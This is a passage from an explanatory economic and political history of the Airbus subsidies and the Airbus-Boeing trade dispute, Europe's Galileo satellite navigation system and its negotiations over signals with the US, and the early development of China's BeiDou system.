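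Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, which left two large manufacturers. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time in 2003. By then it had changed from a consortium into a single company, though its work was still spread across the same four countries. In 2015 it opened an A320 assembly line in Mobile, Alabama.

Airbus later spent many billions of euros on the A380, a double-decker that could carry more than 500 people, but the plane did not succeed because airlines increasingly preferred smaller twin-engined aircraft. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after delivering 251.

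Airbus delivered 793 aircraft in 2025 and aimed for around 870 in 2026, according to its annual results (2026). Boeing delivered 600 in 2025, so Airbus made about 57 per cent of the two companies' deliveries. Airbus's half-year results (2026) report a backlog of 9,222 aircraft at the end of June, more than ten years' work at the rate planned for 2026. In the first ten months of 2026, Airbus won 1,305 net orders and delivered 621 aircraft, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026).

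Airbus may well miss its delivery target. In *Airbus needs 160 to 166 aircraft deliveries in December*, Corry (2026) estimated on 5 December that the company had delivered 704 to 711 aircraft by the end of November. To reach the target, it would have to deliver more aircraft in December than its single-month record of 138, set in December 2019.

One reason is a shortage of American engines. Airlines buying the current A320 choose between engines from Pratt & Whitney, an American company, and CFM, which General Electric owns jointly with the French company Safran. In April, Airbus's first-quarter results (2026) reported that it was still short of engines from Pratt & Whitney. After more than fifty years, Airbus cannot finish many of its aircraft without American suppliers. But it never aimed to be independent of them, and American engines helped it enter the market quickly. Chinese and Russian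 manufacturers have had much more reason to worry about relying on American parts.

### Who gained and who paid

To estimate what would have happened without Airbus, Baldwin and Krugman simulated the market for the A300 and the 767. In their model, each company chooses how many aircraft to make each year, and its production costs fall as it gains experience. They treated the two aircraft as interchangeable. They adjusted the model until it matched the real market in 1984, when the companies sold 48 aircraft at about $50 million each and Airbus had 39.6 per cent of sales. To match those figures, they had to assume that Airbus's production costs were 17 per cent higher than Boeing's for the same number of aircraft.

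In this simulation, Airbus lost money on the A300 even if it required no return on its investment. If public money cost 5 per cent a year, the subsidy came to $1.47 billion in 1974 dollars, well below the $10–12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had no competitor and would have charged about $69 million for a 767 in 1984 instead of $50 million.

These are the estimated effects of Airbus's entry, also at 5 per cent a year:

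| Who was affected | Gain or loss, in millions of 1974 dollars |
|---|---|
| European buyers | +1,434 |
| European taxpayers | −1,471 |
| American buyers | +2,298 |
| Boeing | −5,277 |
| Buyers in the rest of the world | +1,805 |

Europe about broke even, with a loss of $37 million. The United States lost almost $3 billion, because Boeing lost more than American buyers gained. Other countries gained because they paid less for aircraft. Airbus took profits from Boeing, as a subsidy is supposed to do in Krugman's game, but most of the money went to airlines and their passengers, many of them outside Europe.

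The result for Europe depends on the assumed cost of public money. Europe gained $587 million at 3 per cent a year and lost $882 million at 10 per cent. The result also depends on what airlines would have done without the A300 between 1979 and 1981, when it was on sale and the 767 was not. The figures in the table assume they would have waited for Boeing. If they would never have made those purchases, Europe gained about $1 billion at 5 per cent. Baldwin and Krugman thought waiting was more realistic, since getting a new aircraft three years earlier could hardly be worth so much.

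They also had to guess how strongly airlines respond to prices, because they could find no direct estimate. A bigger limitation is that they looked only at the A300. Airbus could use its experience, factories and customers to build the A320, but the model doesn't count that as a benefit of the A300. No one in 1988 could know how long the A300 would last, either. The simulation had Airbus selling 398 by 1998, but Airbus kept the aircraft in production until 2007 and delivered 561.

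Klepper, and later Damien Neven and Paul Seabright in *European Industrial Policy: The Airbus Case* (1995), also used simulations adjusted to fit the market. Irwin and Pavcnik relied more on data in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004). They estimated how airlines choose between wide-bodies and used the results to study a 1992 agreement in which the United States and Europe limited subsidies. Aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the agreement, which is consistent with the loss of subsidies raising the cost of making each aircraft by 5 per cent.

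This agrees with Baldwin and Krugman's finding that buyers had been getting much of the benefit, but doesn't prove it, because other things may have pushed prices up after 1992. Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the A380's arrival and found that it would take more business from Airbus's own wide-bodies than from the Boeing 747. A government that helped pay for the A380 was therefore partly supporting competition with aircraft it had already helped pay for.

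The governments got their money back on some aircraft but not on others. Britain lent £250 million for its share of the A320, which sold well enough to repay the loan and then pay royalties. Germany lent €942 million for the A380 and had recovered only about a third of it when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would end production. In 1998, the German government settled about 9.4 billion marks of old Airbus debts for roughly 1.75 billion.

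Airbus has argued that since 1992 it has repaid European governments more than it has received from them. Even if that is true, taxpayers could still be worse off, because the comparison omits the interest they could have earned and older debts, such as those Germany wrote off. The loan contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't do the full calculation. The evidence suggests that, judged by repayments alone, the A320 was a good investment for governments and the A300 and A380 were poor ones.

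Governments also wanted jobs, exports and an aircraft industry, and they got all three. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, has nevertheless cited the long conflict between Airbus and Boeing as an argument against subsidising strategic industries. American Compass's *How Airbus Took Flight* rejects his account as revisionism. The disagreement is partly about what Europe would have had without Airbus. European engineers would have done other work, which might have been more or less valuable, and European airlines would probably have bought nearly all their large aircraft from Boeing.

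### Washington's response

The American government tried to limit Airbus's subsidies rather than cut off its supply of American engines, which would have hurt General Electric and Pratt & Whitney as well. Under the 1992 agreement, governments could lend up to 33 per cent of the cost of developing a new airliner, and the manufacturer had to repay the loans with interest within 17 years. The agreement also capped indirect support, such as the benefit Boeing got from American military and space research, at 3 per cent of the industry's annual sales.

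The agreement lasted until Airbus overtook Boeing. In October 2004 the United States withdrew from it and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about launch aid. The European Union responded with a complaint about support for Boeing, including research money from NASA and tax breaks from Washington State, where Boeing built most of its aircraft. Over the next fifteen years the WTO found that both sides had given illegal subsidies and had failed to comply with its rulings.

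It then allowed each side to retaliate. In 2019 the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 the European Union put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods, a figure ch-aviation also gives. Both sides taxed aircraft, but they also chose other products to get politicians' attention. Makers of Scotch whisky and French wine lost American sales because of loans to an aircraft company. Krugman had warned in 1987 that subsidies might lead to this kind of retaliation, though his simple game did not include it.

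In June 2021, after 17 years of litigation, Washington and Brussels suspended the tariffs for five years. The terms, published by the office of the US trade representative (USTR, 2021), were fairly loose. Each side said that it "intends" to finance its manufacturer only on market terms and to fund research through an open and transparent process, but they left the details for later talks. Both were also worried about Chinese competition, and they agreed to share information about Chinese subsidies and to look more closely at Chinese investment in their aircraft industries.

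The five years ended in July 2026. The European Commission extended its tariff suspension from 11 July because the United States had not brought back its own tariffs, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026).

Two days before that extension began, President Trump decided not to impose new tariffs on imported aircraft, engines and parts for now. The Commerce Department had investigated and found that foreign governments were still harming American manufacturers and that the country relied too much on foreign suppliers. But it recommended against immediate tariffs (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports*, 2026). Trump ordered negotiations first and kept the option of other measures if they fail. The American industry sells more abroad than the country imports (Desrochers, *Trump decides against tariffs on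 aircraft and parts*, 2026), so it has a lot to lose from a trade war.

By then a new loan had started another argument. In June the European Investment Bank (EIB), which the European Union's member states own, agreed to lend Airbus €3 billion for research and development. In July Boeing asked the American government to press for details, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, cited the loan and Europe's fines on Google as evidence that the Union was targeting successful American companies (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*). On 26 October he said that his office still had no details and that the loan might break the 2021 agreement (Rogelberg, 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*).

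The Commission answered the next day that the loan complied with the agreement. A spokesperson said it was for research in commercial aviation, defence and security, and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026). Airbus and the bank also say the loan is on market terms (Brémont, *prêt européen Airbus, Washington menace la trêve*, 2026).

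They may be right, because a loan that Airbus must repay however many aircraft it sells, at a private bank's interest rate, would be very different from launch aid. Greer can't check this without seeing the terms, and the 2021 agreement called for openness about research funding. The Commission has promised to give his office the information it needs. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute could also damage their wider trade deal, under which the United States charges a 15 per cent tariff on European goods. By late October neither side had brought back the aircraft-dispute tariffs.

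## How Europe built Galileo over American objections

Governments that lent money to Airbus could hope to be repaid from aircraft sales to airlines, but Galileo had to compete with GPS, which is free. In 2000 the European Commission nevertheless expected private companies to pay for much of Galileo, and thought it would need no public subsidies from 2007. The Commission planned to have the system in commercial operation in 2008, but it did not enter service until December 2016, and taxpayers have paid for almost all of it.

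### The case for a second system

In 1994 the European Commission was already unhappy about depending on GPS. *GPS and Galileo* (2008), by US Air Force lieutenant colonel Constantine, summarises the fuller argument the Commission had developed by 1998. Besides its concerns about sovereignty and security, the Commission worried that GPS wasn't good enough for some civilian uses, and that a monopoly supplier might one day charge for it.

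European companies had about 15 per cent of the European market for receivers and services in the late 1990s, and 5 per cent of the world market. The Commission also worried that they would fall further behind if American rivals heard about technical changes first. It expected about 100,000 jobs to depend on Galileo by 2008. In 2004 it forecast that the world market would reach €300 billion in 2020.

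Lindström and Gasparini write that the Commission complained that GPS was sometimes wrong by several dozen metres and worked poorly in the far north. The Commission also said that GPS covered only half of urban districts, where buildings block the view of the sky, and that adding Galileo would raise coverage to 95 per cent. Galileo would come with a service guarantee for some users, including "integrity messages" to warn pilots and ships' crews when they shouldn't trust the signal.

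Lindström and Gasparini thought the argument for Galileo made sense only if it included the industrial and political benefits, because the technical case wasn't convincing by itself. The United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 and was planning two more civilian signals, while Russia intended to revive GLONASS. They thought a receiver that used both GPS and GLONASS should be enough for Europe's civilian needs, though it would lack the integrity messages. They also thought a deliberate American shutdown of GPS was unlikely, because it would hurt the American economy too.

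Several European governments, including those of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, doubted that Galileo would attract the private money it needed. The Commission hoped airlines would be paying customers, but they weren't keen. Vincent De Vroey of the Association of European Airlines told a reporter, "we already have GPS for free." He expected the free version of Galileo to be enough as well.

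Jacques Chirac took the opposite view. In his December 2001 warning about "vassals", he said Europe would become dependent first in science and technology and then in industry and the economy, so he was thinking about much more than war. By then the Pentagon had given Galileo's supporters another reason to talk about independence.

### Wolfowitz's letter

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defence, wrote to the defence ministers of the EU's NATO members. He worried that Galileo would use the same frequencies as the M-code, an encrypted signal the United States was planning for its armed forces. According to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), he asked the ministers to find out whether Galileo would have "military features" and to pass on his concerns to their transport ministers, who were meeting on 7 December.

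Having the key to an encrypted signal doesn't help if jamming on the same frequencies drowns it out. The older GPS military signal overlaps with the civilian one, so heavy jamming of the civilian signal can also interfere with the military one. American engineers put most of the power of the newer military signal, the M-code, further in frequency from the civilian signal so that American forces could jam the civilian signal and keep using the M-code.

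Early plans for Galileo put its encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, in the part of the band meant for the M-code. The European Union would decide who got the keys. If an enemy obtained them, the United States could stop the enemy from using the signal only by jamming those frequencies, which would also disrupt the M-code receivers of American and allied troops.

Constantine says some American observers suspected that Europe had chosen the overlap on purpose, to deter the United States from jamming Galileo. He gives no evidence for this, and there was a more ordinary reason to use the same band, since a receiver can use one antenna and much of the same circuitry for two systems if their signals are close in frequency.

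American officials also thought Galileo was a waste of money. European members of NATO were spending less on defence, and the officials would have preferred them to buy military equipment the alliance lacked instead of copying a service it already had.

The transport ministers failed to agree on Galileo at their December meeting, and a summit at Laeken in Belgium put off the decision until March. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, said publicly that American pressure had increased since the attacks of 11 September. But it is hard to say whether Wolfowitz's letter delayed the project, because ministers also had many doubts about the cost, and AFP found no mention of the letter in public accounts of their meeting. On 26 March 2002 the ministers approved €450 million to begin development.

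### Moving the signals apart

The two sides argued for four years before solving the problem by changing the shape of the signals. The main GPS civilian signal has a frequency of 1575.42 megahertz (MHz). Its code switches up to 1.023 million times a second, which spreads most of the signal's power over about 1 MHz on either side.

A binary offset carrier signal, or BOC, moves the power away from the centre. The satellite multiplies the ordinary signal by a second, much slower wave that flips between plus one and minus one. That flipping wave is mostly a sine wave, and multiplying two sine waves produces one wave at the difference between their frequencies and another at the sum:

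sin(2πf₀t) × sin(2πfₛt) = ½[cos(2π(f₀ − fₛ)t) − cos(2π(f₀ + fₛ)t)]

Here f₀ is the original frequency and fₛ is the frequency of the slower wave. For the M-code, fₛ is 10.23 MHz, so the signal has two humps, at about 1565 and 1586 MHz, with very little power at 1575. The code's switching rate sets the width of each hump. Engineers write the M-code as BOC(10, 5). The 10 is the distance of each hump from the centre, and the 5 is how far each hump spreads on either side of its peak, both in units of 1.023 MHz.

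These are the signals that the two sides agreed on in 2004, with distances from the centre worked out from the figures in the treaty:

| Signal | Type | Centre of each hump | Where most of the power lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS basic civilian | Ordinary | 0 MHz | 0 to 1.0 MHz |
| Galileo open | BOC(1, 1) | 1.0 MHz | 0 to 2.0 MHz |
| GPS M-code | BOC(10, 5) | 10.2 MHz | 5.1 to 15.3 MHz |
| Galileo Public Regulated Service | BOC(15, 2.5) | 15.3 MHz | 12.8 to 17.9 MHz |

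Noise within 2 MHz of the centre therefore blocks both free signals and leaves both encrypted ones largely untouched. The encrypted signals still overlap between 12.8 and 15.3 MHz, but the M-code is weak there, at the edge of its hump.

Europe had wanted a slightly wider open signal, because a receiver can time a wider signal more precisely. The Americans objected that a wider signal would be harder to jam without affecting the M-code. In 2007 the two sides compromised by moving a small part of the open signal's power further from the center frequency, which recovered some of the lost precision.

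### The agreement of June 2004

The United States, the European Community and its 25 member states signed the agreement at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2008). Both sides promised that their systems would not interfere with each other, except locally in areas of military operations. They also promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, and to publish enough technical information for anyone to make receivers for the free signals.

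Europe and the United States also agreed to make Galileo and GPS work together. Each system keeps its own time, and the two clocks can differ by nanoseconds. A receiver using satellites from both would have to treat this difference as a fifth unknown and use a fifth satellite to calculate it. Under the agreement, each system broadcasts the difference, so four satellites in any combination are enough.

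Europe's main concession was to move its encrypted signal and accept a narrower open one. It also accepted that the United States would be able to jam Galileo's open signal in a war zone. Three classified documents contain the tests for a signal's "national security compatibility". At first, only the United States and member states with a suitable security agreement had full access to them. Commission and European Space Agency (ESA) staff with security clearance could read one of the documents or hear it read.

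The United States accepted that Europe would have its own global system, with an encrypted signal outside American control. It also agreed that a future GPS civilian signal would use the same basic design as Galileo's open signal. Charles Ries, an American diplomat, said this would make Galileo's signal "the de facto international standard", as some of its backers had hoped. Constantine adds that Washington promised technical help in developing Galileo.

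Either side can propose a new signal, and the other has three months to raise security or interference concerns. If it does, the two must consult to check that the new signal meets the agreed criteria. The agreement therefore limits how freely Europe can redesign Galileo, and the United States has accepted the same limit on GPS. The agreement initially ran for ten years, with five-year extensions, and either side can leave on a year's notice.

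The agreement protects Galileo's encrypted signal less than the M-code. The two governments agreed only to study ways of protecting the European signal. Since the signals are now mostly separate, American forces could probably jam the European one with little harm to their own. Constantine also repeats a report that American representatives at a conference in London in October 2004 spoke of attacking Galileo's satellites if a hostile power such as China, which had joined the project in 2003, took control of them.

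### Why private companies didn't pay

In 1999 the Commission first estimated that Galileo would cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. By November 2000 the estimate was €3.3 billion, of which the public would pay €1.8 billion. In March 2002 ministers decided that private companies should pay at least two-thirds of the cost of launching most of the satellites and completing the ground stations. In return, a company would get a concession, the right to run Galileo and keep the income.

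Forecasts of that income varied a lot. Lindström and Gasparini compare three, one from the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and two from studies called GEMINUS and GALA. The figures are in millions of euros at 2001 prices:

| Forecast of yearly income | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 66 | 370 | 515 |
| GEMINUS | 75 | 185 | 380 |
| GALA | 55 | 155 | 414 |

The Commission expected Galileo to cost €220 million a year to run, so all three forecasts implied a loss of about €150 million in 2010. Two of them still implied a loss in 2015. By 2020 they implied an annual surplus of €160 million to €295 million. The private share of the building cost was at least €1.4 billion, so recovering it from surpluses of that size would take five to nine years, even without interest. Much of the income in PwC's forecast was to come from royalties on receiver chips, and nobody knew whether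 manufacturers would pay them.

PwC also calculated that Galileo's benefits would be 4.6 times its costs, and supporters often quoted this figure. The figure included savings from better air and sea navigation, most of which would go to airlines and shipping companies. An airline that saves fuel by flying a shorter route doesn't have to share the money with the satellite operator. Galileo could therefore be worth building for Europe as a whole and still be a bad investment for a company.

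The European Court of Auditors severely criticised what happened next in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). It found that the Commission had never worked out what ordinary public procurement would cost, so it had nothing to compare private offers with. The Commission gave the negotiations to a new body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which had no experience of such contracts and started issuing tender documents within eight months of opening.

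Two groups of companies were competing for the concession by late 2004. In 2005 they proposed a joint bid, and the Joint Undertaking accepted, which ended the competition. Member states spent the second half of the year quarrelling about which companies would take part and which countries would get the headquarters and control centres. A mediator arranged a compromise that included more ground facilities than the original plan. The auditors put the extra cost of the delay and the compromise at €103 million.

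Three risks made the deal especially difficult. Bidders didn't want to depend on sales that might not appear for years, when a competitor was free. They didn't want to be responsible for faults in satellites ESA had designed. And nobody knew who would have to pay if a wrong position caused an accident, since there was no suitable insurance or legal model. The auditors compared Galileo with Skynet, a privately financed British military communications system. Skynet used more familiar technology, and its operator had a reliable customer in the Ministry of Defence.

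The negotiations stalled in early 2007. That autumn, EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to fund the whole project from the EU budget, partly with unspent agricultural funds. The public share of the estimated building cost had risen from €1.8 billion to almost €5.6 billion.

### What Galileo has cost

These were the estimates in millions of euros before and after the change:

| Phase | Estimate in 2000 | Revised estimate |
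|---|---|---|
| Definition | 80 | 80 |
| Development and testing in orbit | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Deployment | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Total | 3,330 | 5,580 |

Part of the increase in development costs came from an unrealistic budget. Space projects usually set aside 10 to 40 per cent for unexpected costs, but the European Court of Auditors found no such reserve in Galileo's budget. The Commission had also left out security requirements. Adding them in 2004 led to about 1,000 design changes and an estimated €120 million in extra costs.

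Governments also insisted on a share of the work for their own industries. Europe's main space companies formed a single joint venture to build the system, so ESA had nobody else to hire. It then chose subcontractors partly by how the work would be distributed instead of by price and speed. In 2007 ESA took over as the main contractor, which added about another €350 million to the cost. Airbus also divided work by country, but its managers had to deliver aircraft that airlines would pay for, while Galileo had no customers to apply similar pressure.

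Spending kept rising after 2007. Up to then, Galileo had received €1.94 billion of public money, and the deployment budget was €3.4 billion. The European Commission's *The EU budget enables an independent space and navigation policy for Europe* gives €7 billion for satellite navigation from 2014 to 2020. Together these sums come to about €12 billion by the end of 2020. French national auditors reached a broadly similar total, more than $14 billion from 1994 to 2020, and blamed technical setbacks and poor management, according to the trade magazine ITS International.

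For 2021 to 2027, the EU set aside about €8 billion of its €13.2 billion space budget for satellite navigation, according to BELSPO, the Belgian government's science policy office. If it spends this money evenly, the total will reach about €19 billion by the end of 2026. This sum is rough because it mixes prices from different years and includes EGNOS, a smaller European system that broadcasts corrections to GPS.

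Europe has spent €19 billion on Galileo, about two and a half times as much as planned, before allowing for inflation. The original plan was to spend €3.3 billion on construction and €220 million a year on operation. Operation from 2008 to 2026 would have cost €4.2 billion at that rate, for a total of €7.5 billion.

### Delays, faults and accuracy

Europe had reserved frequencies for Galileo with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but would lose its claim if it didn't use them by June 2006. The first test satellite went up on 28 December 2005 and secured the frequencies. ESA had ordered a second one in case the first failed, but it was not ready until April 2008.

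The first four working satellites followed in 2011 and 2012. In August 2014 a Russian Soyuz rocket put the next two into the wrong orbits after fuel froze in a pipe in its upper stage. Engineers later moved them to better orbits, but the satellites could not join the regular constellation.

A month after Galileo entered service, ESA revealed that nine of the 72 atomic clocks on its 18 satellites had stopped working. Each satellite carries four clocks and needs only one, so Galileo lost no satellites. But more than one clock had failed on some satellites, and the failures threatened to shorten their working lives. ESA changed how it operated the clocks and modified those still on the ground.

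Galileo's most serious failure came in July 2019, when its positioning and timing service stopped for about a week. Equipment in the control centres that predicts the satellites' orbits and clock errors had malfunctioned, so the satellites, though working, could not give receivers accurate figures. Galileo had two control centres partly to protect it from this kind of failure, but they did not prevent it.

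Few people noticed Galileo's failure, because their phones went on using GPS. Supporters had imagined Galileo as Europe's backup if the American system failed, but in its first big test Europe relied on GPS instead. The episode is still a good argument for having two systems, because a fault in one control network is unlikely to affect the other at the same time.

When it works, Galileo is very accurate. In 2017, errors in the satellites' clocks and reported orbits added about 20 centimetres to distance measurements, compared with about 60 for GPS, though newer satellites have since improved GPS. The difference is much smaller for someone using a phone, because reflections from buildings and delays in the atmosphere can add several metres of error. In a city, having more satellites probably helps more than Galileo's better clocks.

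Since January 2023 Galileo has also broadcast free corrections that can let suitable receivers determine their position to within about 20 centimetres. In 2025 it began a service that lets receivers check that the navigation data comes from Galileo. But Europe never introduced the separate safety service with integrity messages. Aircraft get similar warnings from EGNOS, which still corrects only GPS.

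By September 2019 people had bought a billion smartphones that could use Galileo. ESA (2026) now counts Galileo's users in the billions. Most of them never chose it, because phone makers added it to chips that already used GPS. The EU also requires it in the emergency call systems of new car models and, since March 2022, in new smartphones. Constantine had urged Washington to prevent such rules, but the 2004 agreement only required Europe to discuss them first.

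Much less information is available about the Public Regulated Service, which began initial service in 2016. Governments need special receivers and a system for distributing keys before they can use it. Many European weapons and vehicles already have military GPS receivers, which are slow and expensive to replace.

### Foreign rockets and British satellites

Europe built Galileo to avoid depending on foreign satellites, but it relied on foreign rockets to launch most of the Galileo satellites. Of the 34 in orbit, 16 went up on Russian Soyuz rockets and four on Falcon 9s, made by the American company SpaceX. The other 14 went up on Europe's Ariane rockets.

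Soyuz was cheaper than Ariane 5 for launching two satellites at a time, and from 2011 it could take off from the European spaceport in French Guiana. ESA's *Watch Galileo launch on night of 4-5 December* announced the last of these Soyuz flights, which carried satellites 27 and 28 in 2021. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine and soon withdrew its staff from French Guiana. Europe was retiring Ariane 5, and the replacement rocket was years late.

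The EU turned to the American company SpaceX for two Galileo launches from Florida in 2024, after agreeing with the US government on how to protect the satellites' secret equipment. Unlike with the Symphonie satellite, Washington didn't demand commercial restrictions in return, but Europe would have found them hard to refuse. Ariane 6 finally launched a pair of Galileo satellites in December 2025.

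Britain also learned from Galileo what it is like to depend on someone else's system. The British company Surrey Satellite Technology had built the first test satellite and the navigation equipment for most of the others. After Britain voted to leave the Union, the Commission barred British companies from the most secret work and moved a backup security centre from England to Spain. Under rules that Britain had helped write as a member, British forces would lose the automatic right to use the encrypted signal.

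The British government was angry and announced in 2018 that it would build its own system, with satellites expected to cost between £3 billion and £5 billion. It spent tens of millions of pounds on planning before giving up in 2020. Britain wanted a duplicate of GPS for the same reason as the rest of Europe, but it would have had to pay for it alone, while GPS was still free and American military signals were available through NATO.

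### The next satellites

Europe has four more first-generation satellites to launch, and is building a second generation to replace the older ones. In October 2026 ESA ordered four more second-generation satellites from Airbus and the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, bringing the total ordered to 16. It expects to launch the first of the 16 in 2028. When the EU placed the original orders in 2021, it hoped to launch the first by the end of 2024.

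The new satellites will be able to communicate with each other, so they will depend less on ground stations. They will also have electric engines, better antennas and new clocks. ESA's *New brain for Galileo* (2026) describes a more flexible signal generator. On 3 July, a control centre in Germany connected for the first time with one of the new satellites, which was still in Italy, according to ESA's *Ground Control to Galileo Second Generation* (2026).

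### If Europe lost GPS

If GPS broke down or the United States turned it off, most European phones and new cars would keep working, though their positions would be somewhat less accurate in cities. Power grids and phone networks could still get the time from Galileo if their receivers support it. Aviation would have more trouble, because many airliners have receivers that use only GPS, and EGNOS would have no GPS signals to correct.

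Constantine thought Europeans were wrong to advertise Galileo as more dependable than GPS. He argued that the United States would jam both free signals in a war. He is probably right about a battlefield where American forces are operating. But a jammer covers a limited area, and the United States cannot degrade Galileo everywhere the way it could degrade GPS. European governments can also use Galileo's encrypted signal, unless someone jams that too.

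Russian jamming has been a more common problem than American jamming. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because of GPS interference. Galileo only partly solves this problem, because its main open signal is in the same narrow band as the GPS one. Sharing the band makes receivers cheaper but also lets a single jammer block both signals. A receiver that also uses Galileo's other frequencies is more likely to keep working, and checking the data can expose some fake signals.

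A 2002 estimate cited by Lindström and Gasparini put the cost to European economies of losing GPS at between €130 million and €500 million a day. Europe now spends a little over €1.1 billion a year on satellite navigation. By this crude calculation, Galileo would need to prevent between two and nine days of lost service a year to be worth the money as insurance alone. GPS has never failed worldwide for that long, but Europe relies on satellite navigation far more than it did in 2002, so each lost day would probably cost more now. The calculation also ignores the everyday benefit of having more satellites.

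### What Europe earned from a free signal

Galileo has earned almost nothing directly. PwC had forecast that it would earn €515 million in 2020 from chip royalties and paid services. The EU never introduced the royalties, or the tax on receivers that the Commission had also considered. In 2018 it decided to make the planned commercial high-accuracy service free, and the service began providing corrections in 2023. Charging much for it would have been difficult because private companies already sold such a service to farmers and surveyors.

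The wider commercial benefits are harder to judge. European companies won contracts for satellites, clocks and ground stations, and some European receiver makers do well in specialised markets. But American and Taiwanese companies, such as Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek, make most of the navigation chips in phones. Anyone can build a Galileo receiver without paying the system's owner, as with GPS. This openness helped Galileo spread quickly but gave European companies no special advantage in phone chips, the biggest part of the market.

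Nobody has shown whether the Commission's 100,000 jobs ever appeared. The EU auditors' report *EU space programmes Galileo and Copernicus* (2021) found that the EU still had no reliable statistical method for measuring the benefits of its satellites and no comprehensive strategy for getting more people to use them.

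## How China built BeiDou in stages and got it used

In 1983, a Chinese scientist proposed a navigation system separate from GPS, and China took until 2020 to build one that worked worldwide. Accounts of BeiDou often begin with two later incidents for which there is little evidence, in which the United States supposedly cut off GPS to a Chinese cargo ship in 1993 and to Chinese missiles in 1996.

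### The ship and the missiles

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons materials to Iran. Washington told countries in the region not to let the ship dock, and it spent 24 days stranded in the Indian Ocean. Inspectors then searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such materials. China also accused the United States of jamming the ship's GPS. The Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* treats this as an allegation, citing a Chinese article from 2020. Chen's *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival* repeats it as fact.

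Local jamming is possible, but the *Yinhe* was stranded because no port would take it, and Chinese satellites would not have changed that.

The missile story comes from an unnamed retired officer quoted by a Hong Kong newspaper in 2009 (Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*). In 1996 the Chinese army fired three missiles into the sea near the Taiwanese port of Keelung as a warning. The first hit its target, he said, but "we lost track of the second and the third". Wilson (2017), in *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States*, a staff paper for a US congressional commission, adds that the army blamed the loss on an unexpected disruption of GPS.

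This account is one man's recollection thirteen years after the event. The newspaper article also wrongly attributes the crisis to a statement that Taiwan's president did not make until 1999. The army may have lost the missiles, but a faulty receiver, a faulty missile or local jamming could also have caused this.

Beijing Review's *Your Place in the World* (2009) dates the idea for BeiDou to 1983, when the scientist Chen Fangyun proposed locating people with two satellites. The government approved a project in 1986, and researchers demonstrated the method in 1989. In January 1994 the government approved building the system and named it BeiDou. The magazine's chronology includes neither incident, though a state magazine might prefer to omit a humiliation. According to Wilson, the army had worried about depending on foreign navigation since at least the mid-1980s.

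The system China approved in 1994 would not have helped in either case. Forden (2004) calculated in *The Military Capabilities and Implications of China's Indigenous Satellite-Based Navigation System* that its coverage began around the eastern tip of Arabia, so a ship entering the Persian Gulf would have left it. The system reportedly couldn't locate anything moving faster than about 1,000 kilometres an hour, and ballistic missiles fly several times faster.

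The incidents may still have helped BeiDou's supporters get money. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes how a shortage of funds slowed the early work. China's leaders were prioritizing human spaceflight, and some saw no reason to replace a free service. The *Yinhe* affair ended about four months before the approval of January 1994, so it could have swayed the decision, but the missile launches came too late to do so. The retired officer, however, was explaining why China wanted a global system, and his story is more believable as an explanation of that later decision.

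### Locating people with two satellites

BeiDou-1 needed only two satellites, rather than the four GPS needs, because a control centre on the ground did the timing and calculations. Both satellites were in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite turns with the Earth and so stays over the same spot.

Forden describes the procedure. The control centre sends out a timed signal through a satellite, the user's terminal transmits it back, and the satellite relays it to the centre. The signal covers the distance from the centre to the satellite (d) twice and the distance from the satellite to the user (r) twice. If the whole trip takes a time t, and c is the speed of light, then

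r = ct/2 − d

apart from small delays in the equipment. The centre knows d and uses its own clock for both departure and arrival, so the user's clock doesn't matter. Repeating this with the other satellite gives a second distance.

The system gets a third distance by treating the centre of the Earth as an imaginary satellite. Its distance from the user is the Earth's radius plus the user's height above sea level. The control centre doesn't know that height, so it guesses, calculates a position, looks up the height of the ground there on a digital map and calculates again. Based on the geometry, an error of 100 metres in height moves the calculated position by roughly 90 metres near Beijing and by more than 200 metres on the island of Hainan, in the far south.

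With good maps, BeiDou-1 was about as accurate as GPS in most of China. The whole exchange, including sending the position back to the user, took less than three quarters of a second. But users had to transmit a signal, which could reveal where a soldier was, and the control centre could serve only a limited number of users.

The two-way link was also BeiDou-1's best feature. Users could send each other messages of up to 120 characters, and a taxi company could see where all its cars were. After the Wenchuan earthquake in 2008, the Chinese press praised the messaging service more than the positioning.

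The satellites reportedly carried no atomic clocks, so China could start a service before it had mastered one of the hardest parts of satellite navigation. But it needed a new type of communications satellite to base them on. The first of that type leaked fuel and missed its orbit in 1994, and the next did not reach orbit until 1997. China launched its first two BeiDou satellites in late 2000 and a spare in 2003. Pollpeter and colleagues date the working system from 2003.

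### China joins Galileo

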